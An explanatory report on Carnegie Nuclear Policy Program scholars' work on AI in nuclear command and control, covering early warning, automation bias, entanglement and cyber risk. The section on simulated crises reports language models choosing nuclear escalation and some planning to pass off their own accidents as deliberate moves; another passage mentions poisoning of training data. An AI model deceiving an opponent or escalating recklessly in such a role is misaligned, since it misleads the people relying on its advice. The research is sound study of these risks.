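# Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program on AI in Nuclear Command and Control

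## The program, its scholars and the system they study

The Nuclear Policy Program is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its scholars study how nuclear war might start and how governments could make it less likely, through work on deterrence, arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Some of them now also write about artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Much of the expert debate concerns uses such as merging radar and satellite data or drafting options for a commander, rather than the computer the public knows from films, which decides to start a war.

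In October 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Nuclear Policy* page listed five projects, on arms control, the nuclear order, nuclear energy, climate, and entanglement (the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear military systems). None is devoted to AI, so the program's work on AI comes from individual scholars. Ankit Panda, the Stanton Senior Fellow and author of the book *The New Nuclear Age* (2025), lists the link between AI and nuclear weapon systems as a current research interest. In *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, an episode of the podcast Panda hosts, Reiner and Panda (2026) discussed how AI could reshape command systems in all nine nuclear-armed states. Tong Zhao, a senior fellow who also belongs to Carnegie China, sat on a July 2026 panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems (Kimball 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). James Acton,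 who co-directs the program with Toby Dalton, came to AI from earlier work on threats to command systems. Lindsay Rand wrote on the subject in 2024 as a nonresident scholar and still holds that post.

Former members of the program also speak about AI in nuclear command and control. Pranay Vaddi, listed as a past fellow by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020), later ran arms control policy at the US National Security Council. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Vaddi discussed where AI could enter nuclear command and early warning. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the views of current staff are their own, as are Vaddi's. What Panda, Zhao, Acton and Rand have each argued about AI in NC3 is likewise attributable to them individually rather than to Carnegie.

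The Nuclear Policy Program is easily confused with two other bodies. One is the Endowment's Technology and International Affairs Program, which also publishes on AI and deterrence; Ariel Levite holds a post in both programs. The other is Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate institution that makes grants. It awarded $3.2 million in September 2025 for research on emerging technology and nuclear danger, according to its *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025). Its grantees disagree with one another. Tom Weis and Alice Saltini warn that AI "reasoning" models could shorten decision times and set off cascading failures, while Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton see little evidence that any technology of the past decade has significantly changed a nuclear-armed state's strategy.

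### From sensor to launch order

The American system is the best documented. It consists of perhaps 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Operating and modernizing it will cost about $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. In written Senate testimony in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the nuclear forces, divided the system's work into Detect, Decide and Direct.

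Detection starts with heat. Infrared satellites watch the whole globe for the plume of a rising missile. Large radars pick the missile up some minutes later, once it has climbed into their field of view. The radar sites include Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and northern England, according to a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Newer rules may have replaced that instruction, but it gives an unusually close look at the procedure. In it, as Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, explains, STRATCOM breaks warning into three jobs:

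- detection, which means picking a real launch out of noise such as aurora or solar glare;
- discrimination, which means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States cares about;
- notification of the command centers.

Each job involves a trade-off between doing it well and avoiding false reports. Commanders can adjust the balance, but the possibility of a false report "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a regional war, they choose speed and accept more false reports. For an attack on North America, they want almost none. A machine-learning detector would involve the same trade-off, and someone would still have to choose the balance.

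In the next stage, assessment, software and officers combine the incoming data, and the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, judges whether North America is under attack. The United States applies dual phenomenology, which means that two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar, must both support the warning. Sunlight that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor will probably not cause one in a radar at the same moment. Waiting for both sources delays the assessment, since the radars detect the missile later. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes the rule as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. The Congressional Research Service describes it more narrowly, as part of how the warning system reaches the assessment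 it passes to the president.

If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and the country's top officers, who describe the attack and explain the options. The president alone then decides. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a policy paper that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority describes the procedure. A military aide carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president picks one, or asks STRATCOM for an alternative if time allows, and proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and from there to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule it, though doubts about its legality might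 lead to consultation and a changed order.

All of this has to happen within a missile's flight time, which is around 30 minutes from Russia and may be half that from a submarine near the US coast. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have under 10 minutes of that time to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, released a 1975 RAND study that put the time between a presidential decision and Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at "about seven minutes". If that figure still holds, a submarine attack with a 15-minute flight time would leave roughly eight minutes for detection, assessment, conference and decision combined.

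The time pressure comes mostly from launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. US documents also use a closely related term, "launch under attack". America's land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so an enemy knows where to aim. In a 1968 history, the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that could hit the silos first. The option entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

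A president does not have to launch on warning of an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that US forces have a second-strike capability, meaning they can absorb an initial attack and still retaliate. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can take off early in a crisis. Critics still want to give up the option to launch on warning. They cite several false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already wait, that nobody is likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Both sides agree that a president could wait, but they disagree about whether one would, with generals in the room and only a few minutes to decide. Peacetime evidence cannot settle that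 disagreement.

### Where AI could enter

In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The organizers published the results in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which also includes a background paper by Panda. Participants sorted the possible uses of AI into eight categories. Five correspond to parts of the chain just described, and the other three cover work in the background.

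| Step in the chain | Category | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and assessment | Situation monitoring | Combining data from many sensors, including early warning of launches |
| Options prepared for the president | Planning | Drafting and checking war plans and targeting |
| Conference and decision | Decision-making | Supporting the conference; advising the president or commanders |
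| Sending the order | Communications | Routing messages and changing pathways as conditions change |
| Directing the forces | Force direction | Anything from sturdier links to fully automated launch authority |
| Background work | Research and development | Simulating nuclear explosions and the aging of warheads |
| Background work | Diagnostics and maintenance | Predicting faults in NC3 equipment and nuclear forces |
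| Background work | Force management | Logistics, training and force planning |

Participants saw relatively little danger in research and potentially extreme danger in decision support. Experts disagree about early warning. Some at the roundtable thought that using AI to merge warning data might make an accidental error more likely. Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has no post in the Carnegie program, wrote in another background paper that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of today's semi-automated assessment. Long gives no error rates for either, so his informed judgment is hard for outsiders to check.

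"AI" can refer to very different systems, and arguments go wrong when people confuse them. Panda distinguishes narrow AI, which means machine-learning systems built for well-defined tasks, from general-purpose AI, which can reason in a more open-ended way through complex tasks. A program that learns to tell a missile plume from a brush fire by recognizing patterns is narrow. Engineers can test it against records of past launches, although no one has records of a real nuclear attack.

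A language model that advises a commander is a different matter, because there is no known correct answer to "what should we do now?" against which to check its advice. Such a model would be decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who keeps the authority to decide. Long shows how it could be introduced gradually. Presidents already have a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Moving it to a tablet would seem to change little. Later versions could add three-dimensional displays, then links to databases, then a system that predicts what the president is trying to ask, and then recommended courses of action with pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the last. Part of the danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make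 them doubt it.

Automated launch removes the human decision altogether, and it does not require sophisticated software. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. Long attributes this to politics, since Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate the decision. A ruler with the same worries today might be tempted to use an AI that imitates his own judgment.

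Under some proposals, if a missile failed at launch, AI could find another to cover its target and work out which target that would leave uncovered. Long ranks letting AI redesign an attack this way among the riskier uses, even if it could act only after presidential authorization.

### What is publicly known of present use

Nuclear command and control already uses some AI, if the term includes old-fashioned software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which came out of an earlier workshop in February 2025, reports that the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people, at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to merge early-warning data from multiple command centers. The paper says the United States was "likely exploring" machine learning, but it was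 unclear whether it was considering generative AI, the family that includes ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the equipment was also too old to run modern AI. Long reports that, outside NC3 itself, the agency that analyzes US satellite images uses machine learning for much of the first pass, and that those images are used for both nuclear and conventional targeting.

Cotton's testimony is the most quoted official statement, and people often overstate it. Carnegie Corporation's article says Cotton testified that STRATCOM "is incorporating" AI into the command architecture. But his written testimony uses the future tense, saying that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). In the same passage, he asks for data scientists and describes a gap still to be bridged before AI enters the nuclear systems architecture. The most concrete use in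 the testimony is cybersecurity, where Cotton wanted AI to help detect and respond to intrusions into NC3 networks.

Cotton also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The wording comes from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It is broader than a promise that a person will give the order, since "informing" could also cover warning and assessment. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress added a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

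Outsiders cannot tell how closely practice matches these statements. The public record does not show which NC3 systems contain machine learning, what data trained it, how often it is wrong, or what an officer sees when it flags a launch. Participants in the 2025 workshop, including executive-branch staff, knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, though classified guidance may exist. Scholars in the program cannot inspect the system's software, so they reason mostly from its known structure, its past failures and what officials choose to disclose.

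They know even less about the other large arsenals. China now has large early-warning radars and infrared satellites, and in December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that these let it launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike detonates. That posture exposes Beijing to the false-alarm problem that Washington and Moscow have faced for decades. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that AI enhances China's command and surveillance functions, but the institute relies partly on technical journals and media reports because official Chinese sources leave much unclear. Russia inherited the Soviet command network, and public accounts don't establish whether Perimetr or any successor uses machine learning.

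## False warnings and too much trust in machines

In September 1983, in the best-known false alarm of the Cold War, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. According to *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a different judgment would have given Soviet leaders reason to fire. Nobody knows whether they would have fired.

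Petrov later described his reasoning to journalists. The system showed only five missiles, and he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with five. Ground radars had picked up nothing. The satellites were new, and he did not much trust them. The usual explanation of the error is sunlight glinting off high clouds.

Software that learns from examples might have handled the clouds correctly if its examples had included sunlight at that angle. It is harder to see how it would have reached the argument about five missiles, because that argument rested on what an enemy would sensibly do, which no sensor records.

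### How a learned detector goes wrong

Because no real nuclear missile attack is on record, engineers have to train a detector partly on simulated attacks, which reflect their designers' guesses about how an enemy would strike.

A detector that does well on familiar data may do badly when conditions change. In a war, conventional missiles and debris could fill the sky and some sensors could be jammed or destroyed, so the data would look least like the training set when the warning mattered most. Participants in the February 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

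An enemy can also try to fool the system. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists data poisoning, the planting of misleading examples in training data, among the civilian failures that could spread to military systems. In the War on the Rocks podcast episode *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Panda and RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has written a book on AI and nuclear warfare, discussed the limits of what computers can do and the difficulty of adapting AI to an opponent who deceives. At an October 2025 event summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The New Nuclear Age* (2025), Panda said AI might help states find hidden nuclear forces and might equally help them hide and disguise their own. He was not convinced that the world was certain to reach either extreme.

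A detector usually gives a confidence score with its result, and an officer who sees "99.9%" will probably read it as the chance that missiles are coming. The actual chance may be much lower, because real attacks are so rare.

### What an alarm is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack in any one observation period is 1 in 10 million. A first sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 quiet periods. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

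P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is about 1%. Ten billion observation periods would contain about 1,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 999 of them, but it would also produce about 100,000 false alarms.

Now add a second sensor with the same detection rate and a much worse false-alarm rate, 1 in 1,000. Officers act only if both sensors report an attack.

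| Warning system | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 999 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| Both sensors, with independent errors | 998 | 100 | about 91% |
| Both sensors, where a shared AI model makes the second repeat half of the first one's false alarms | 998 | about 50,000 | about 2% |

The second sensor gives false alarms a hundred times as often as the first, but it still raises the figure from 1% to 91% because it errs at different times. Dual phenomenology relies on this difference. In the last row, the satellites and radars still work on different physical principles, so they formally satisfy the rule. But one model now interprets both, and if just half the errors are shared, nearly all the benefit is lost. This could happen, for example, if engineers let the infrared result influence how the model interprets a faint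 radar track.

The starting chance of attack matters just as much. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the first sensor alone would mean a 91% chance of attack. Nobody can measure the starting chance, and an analyst who already believes war is near will find the same alarm far more convincing.

A confidence score can hide how likely an alarm is to be false. Engineers often train detectors on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because the rare event would barely appear in a realistic sample. A model trained this way would give the first sensor's alarm a score of about 99.999%, even though Bayes' rule puts the probability of a real attack at 1% on the same evidence. The officer sees the higher number unless someone corrects the display for the rarity of attacks.

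### How readily people defer

Petrov doubted his machine. Experiments can test whether other people would do the same, and two of the larger ones use a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to look at a partly hidden image of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

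Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after its advice. That chance peaked at 25% for those who knew a little more and dropped to 16% for those who knew the most. These figures include sensible changes of answer, so they measure reliance and are a poor guide to error.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at errors directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The estimates are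 about 8% and 18% when counting only the rounds in which it was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but concede that they cannot prove it. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the trial counts suggest it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject.

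Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, and the cadets had no way to know that. An officer who sees a certified warning system would be in a similar position. A long record of accuracy may make the problem worse. A review that the researchers cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, so people are likely to stop checking a warning system that has been right for twenty years.

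Operators have trusted automated systems too much in some real incidents and too little in others. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defense system misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because the operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew overrode the system.

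None of these people was deciding on nuclear war, and Panda doubts that presidents would defer to software. According to *The wages of a nuclear war*, a review in Engelsberg Ideas, his 2025 book *The New Nuclear Age* reports that few experts in or outside government want AI in decisions on nuclear use, and that in simulations people under pressure listen more to trusted human confidants than to computers. Bell (2026), also reviewing the book, notes that it treats different technologies separately and acknowledges how uncertain their effects are.

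The 2023 survey partly supports Panda. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, people switched most often when that adviser was a human analyst. But a president's confidants would be working from a warning assessment that software may already have shaped. Automation bias could cause harm several steps below the president, among officers with less time and less standing to object.

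### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises on a crisis could also misjudge it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn of the 21 games, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

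At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Time limits changed behavior sharply. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them to the other models, but with a deadline it escalated much further and won 75% of the time.

The rule about accidents is the part most relevant to false warnings. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the opponent had to guess whether the action was intended. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Some models planned to take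 advantage of their own accidents by letting the other side think they were deliberate.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a newspaper headline that described the models in Payne's games as "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", and calls the headline accurate. Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support that comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with humans in an earlier study that Payne cites. They found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

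Payne's scoring also complicates the results, because it gave territory to whichever side escalated further in a turn, so a model that escalated was partly just playing the game well. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Newer models have since replaced all three. A contest between two programs also can't show what would happen if one of them advised a skeptical human, which is the arrangement governments are more likely to adopt. Even with these limitations, the games suggest that safety tests should include deadlines, because GPT-5.2 would have passed a test made up of open-ended crises, and that result would have been a poor guide to how it behaved when time was short.

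### Organizations and the people in them

In his background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Panda argues that it would not be enough for engineers to solve all of these problems and build a model that did exactly what its designers intended. He blames the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, on misperception, human psychology, poor communication, misaligned incentives and "organizational pathologies", and not fundamentally on the existence of the bomb. He therefore wants attention to go beyond technical alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend) to the safety culture of the organizations that deploy it. He expects this to be difficult because rivalry between states gives those organizations reasons to rush deployment and cut corners on testing.

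The Patriot accidents fit his argument, since the crews' habit of defaulting to the automatic settings came from practice and training as much as from software. Discussing their own findings, Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that even an officer free of automation bias will follow bad advice if standing procedures require more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants.

Panda's most specific proposal is to widen the screening of people who work with nuclear weapons as AI spreads into nuclear command and control. The US military already vets these people through its Personnel Reliability Program. Panda acknowledges that such programs have had lapses but thinks the principle is sound. One of his reasons for wider screening, unusual in this debate, is that there are publicly reported cases of people's behavior changing after they interacted with AI systems. An officer cleared last year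 might therefore be less reliable after months of working with a persuasive AI assistant.

In his short essay, he does not say what the wider screening would look for or whether it would cover the contractors who build and update the models. Because screening applies to individuals, it would do little to stop a command from buying a system too early or treating an officer who questions the system as a nuisance.

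### The case for AI in warning

Human error is also the best argument for using more AI. Assessment is already semi-automated, so the choice is between older and newer software. Austin Long writes in his roundtable paper that AI could speed up an assessment by comparing a new signal with records of past launches, and could also add intelligence about an enemy's readiness or patrol patterns.

In the worked example, that intelligence would adjust the starting chance of attack. It could expose a false alarm on a calm day but make one more believable in a crisis, because an enemy that has raised its alert level out of fear may look much like one that is about to strike.

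Long thinks AI might also prevent more ordinary mistakes. He suggests that machine analysis of images may make targeting errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less likely. He also mentions the US Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons and components in 2007, but he does not show that software would have caught either mistake.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could give commanders more time to make informed decisions by improving their awareness of a fast-moving situation, with "potentially stabilizing effects". The same passage suggests that AI could help them preempt an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike more quickly, but the enemy is unlikely to find that stabilizing. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand the risks better.

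Supporters generally attach conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the goal as calibration, where people's expectations of a technology match its real performance. The Federation of American Scientists drew more concrete policy options from the roundtable. Under these options, evaluators would test each use separately for false alarms, resistance to manipulation, and drift in performance over time. They would also test people and software together under realistic conditions, not the model alone. A tool that the military adopted for a supporting job would need a new review, new tests and new authorization before it moved closer to decisions.

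Testers can measure false alarms in peacetime because quiet periods are plentiful. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, about 300,000 quiet periods in a row without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Independence between sensors is much harder to establish. To learn how often a second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes, testers need many mistakes to examine. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would take about 10 million quiet periods to collect a hundred, and all of them would be from peacetime.

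## Less time to decide and threats to command systems

AI could give a president more time to decide on nuclear use, or less. Faster software might save a minute or two between the detection of a launch and the briefing. But AI could also speed up the war, or make leaders fear for their weapons and command links, so that they feel they have to act sooner. Saving a minute on assessment is little help to a leader who thinks the warning satellites are about to stop working.

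AI could shorten the work of comparing data and preparing options after radars confirm a satellite warning, but it can't remove the wait for that confirmation. If a submarine attack left eight minutes for everything up to the decision, even one extra minute would matter. But the president would get that minute only if nobody else used it. Officers might use it to recheck the warning, which could be a good use, or to add options to the briefing. Planners might also come to rely on the faster system and expect an earlier answer.

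Conventional targeting gives a rough idea of how the time AI saves might be used. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official with no post in the Carnegie program, cites press reports on Project Maven, an American AI targeting system. An operator could reportedly approve up to 80 targets an hour with it and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, so the time saved was used to approve more targets rather than to think longer about each one. The comparison is limited because a president makes one decision rather than a series of them.

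Ford still thinks decision support could help a president, who now has a limited set of prepared attack plans and only minutes to change them. A president who wanted to spare some targets and add others could ask software to draft an alternative plan and estimate its military effect and civilian deaths. Ford concedes that experienced advisers with hours or days would do better, but a president facing an attack warning would not have hours. In his view, well-designed software could leave more room for moral judgment than the present system does.

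This is a good argument about choosing between attacks. It is less relevant to judging whether the warning is real, which matters most in a false alarm. A president also doesn't need software to have the option to wait. And because a president could not check a casualty estimate in eight minutes, automation bias could lead them to trust it too much.

Ford himself worries more about AI in conventional war. Software that selects targets to win a conventional campaign might pick a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy's leaders might then feel they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them. Scholars in the Carnegie program had analyzed much of this danger by 2018, without considering AI.

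### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

James Acton developed the theory in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). His shorter paper with Li Bin and Tong Zhao, *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), covers China and Russia in more detail. The theory starts with equipment that serves two purposes. US early-warning satellites and radars watch for nuclear attack and trigger defenses against conventional missiles. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space. China has disclosed less, but some of its missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, so their command links may be located side by side.

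An enemy could have sound military reasons to attack this equipment in a war that nobody meant to turn nuclear. China might hit US warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past American defenses. The United States might bomb Russian radars to stop Russia from using them against American satellites. The other side's response would depend on how it interprets the loss.

One possibility is what Acton calls misinterpreted warning, where the victim mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Officials in Washington who had just lost their satellites might conclude that the enemy was blinding them because it was about to launch.

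US officials might also escalate without believing that a nuclear attack was coming. US war plans include damage limitation, which means destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can be fired. Hunting mobile missiles requires very capable sensors and communication links. If an enemy were destroying these, officials might fear that damage limitation would no longer be possible by the time the war turned nuclear, and feel pressure to act while they could. Acton calls this the damage-limitation window.

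Acton later added a preface saying he does not think such an operation would succeed. In his view, the United States cannot take away Russia's or China's second-strike capability, now or in the foreseeable future. The danger is that political leaders may not understand how badly the plan would probably go.

Crisis instability is the older and more familiar fear of losing one's nuclear forces to a first strike. Acton and colleagues thought it applied mainly to Russia and China. American forces hunting ordinary attack submarines could appear to be hunting those that carry nuclear missiles. They could also mistake a nuclear-armed Chinese missile for a conventional one and destroy it.

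Frightened governments could escalate a crisis well before anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Russia might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire quickly if its radars then detected an attack or were destroyed. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but if it moved nuclear missiles out of their bases for safety, the United States might think it was preparing to fire them. The United States might strike anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, it threatened to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on command and warning systems.

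Entanglement could also leave the president with less time to decide and weaker evidence. If the United States lost its infrared satellites, the first sign of a launch would come minutes later, when radars detected it. Officers would also lack one of the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology requires.

Acton and colleagues do not mention AI, so extending their argument to it is an inference. The most plausible inference is Ford's, that AI would make it harder for leaders to follow their own battle plan and stop a strike that made military sense but risked nuclear escalation. On the other hand, planners could give the software a list of forbidden targets, which it might apply more reliably than tired officers would. But the list would be only as good as the planners' knowledge of an enemy's secret command network.

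The 2018 paper first recommends steps each government could take alone, because relations were already too poor for much else. Governments could study the risks, teach leaders about them, build more resilient command systems and plan operations that an enemy would be less likely to misread. Acton and colleagues noted that few people in China or Russia considered inadvertent escalation a serious risk. They argued that this confidence makes such escalation more likely, since leaders who dismiss the possibility do little to prevent it and then assume the worst about ambiguous events. For the longer term, they suggested that the United States and Russia consider a ban on dedicated anti-satellite weapons.

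### Intruders in the network

Unlike a missile strike on a radar, a cyber intrusion may go undetected for months, and its purpose may stay unclear even after someone finds it. For *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) examined this problem over four years of meetings between American and Chinese experts. Ariel Levite held a post in the Nuclear Policy Program at the time, and the Chinese team included Li Bin, who had worked on the entanglement paper.

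The main difficulty is that spies and saboteurs need the same access. The study quotes a veteran operator: "when you are in, you are in". A government that finds foreign code in its command network cannot quickly tell whether the intruder wants to read messages or block them. The intruder may not know either what the code will do in a system so secret and so old. The study singles out four situations:

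- a state spies inside the core of a rival's NC3;
- a state spies in a shared or supporting system, such as a power supply, perhaps without knowing that nuclear forces depend on it;
- a state attacks a shared system to win a conventional war, with no nuclear purpose;
- a government that already fears cyberattack blames one for a technical fault or a human mistake.

The last case, which requires no intruder, is the one Levite and colleagues connect most directly to AI. They write that such cases become more likely as states build AI into NC3, and they expect AI to make these systems harder to understand, even for the people who run them. A government that has lost confidence in its command network might also turn to AI for analysis and decisions, or hand launch authority to local commanders. Automating in response to a cyber threat could therefore make later malfunctions harder to explain.

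These are short remarks in a long study that predates today's models. A reasonable inference is that AI able to find software flaws would lead to more intrusions that could be misread. The same tools would also help defenders repair the flaws.

The first recommendation is for each government to review a cyber operation internally before launching it, checking its political consequences, technical side effects, chain of command, intelligence costs and legality. Either country could do this alone and in secret. The study also explores a mutual promise to stay out of each other's core NC3. In one version, neither side would have to list its systems, since a list would identify targets. Instead, a country that found an intruder would tell the suspected government, which would be expected to withdraw. However, the intruder would learn from each complaint that it had found something important.

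Chinese participants generally welcomed a promise of this kind. American experts mostly thought it unwise or impractical, because they thought it might weaken deterrence and doubted that China would keep it. The Americans favored controlling hackers and other third parties, which the Chinese thought unrealistic in the political climate. Other proposals were to require approval at the highest level for cyberattacks on NC3 and to put warning satellites off limits. Internal review looks the most achievable of these, since it does not depend on trust.

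### Could AI find every weapon?

If AI let one state destroy another's nuclear forces or cut them off from their leaders, the second state would have good reason to fear a first strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani assessed this possibility in a Foreign Affairs essay and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems. Both are affiliated with Carnegie but work outside the Nuclear Policy Program. They conclude that second-strike capability will probably survive, but that efforts to protect it could make the world more dangerous.

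To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons, stop the launch order, or shoot down whatever was launched. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker.

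Mobile missile launchers look more exposed, because machine learning is well suited to spotting vehicles in satellite images. Lalwani, citing work by Thomas MacDonald, formerly of Carnegie, says defenders can counter this cheaply by hanging netting over roads and building decoys. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may even help the side that is hiding. He calls this a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

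An invented example shows how demanding the task is. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 separate targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.95% for each target. If errors tended to occur together, complete success would be more likely, but so would a large failure, for example if one type of decoy fooled the software everywhere.

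Govind Pimpale, another writer outside the program, thinks this understates the danger. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) warns that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. A surprise attack would then have to hit a few known bases instead of scattered vehicles. Even if the launchers had dispersed, Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could find most of them. AI might also cut costs enough to put some 100,000 interceptors in space to stop missiles that survived the strike.

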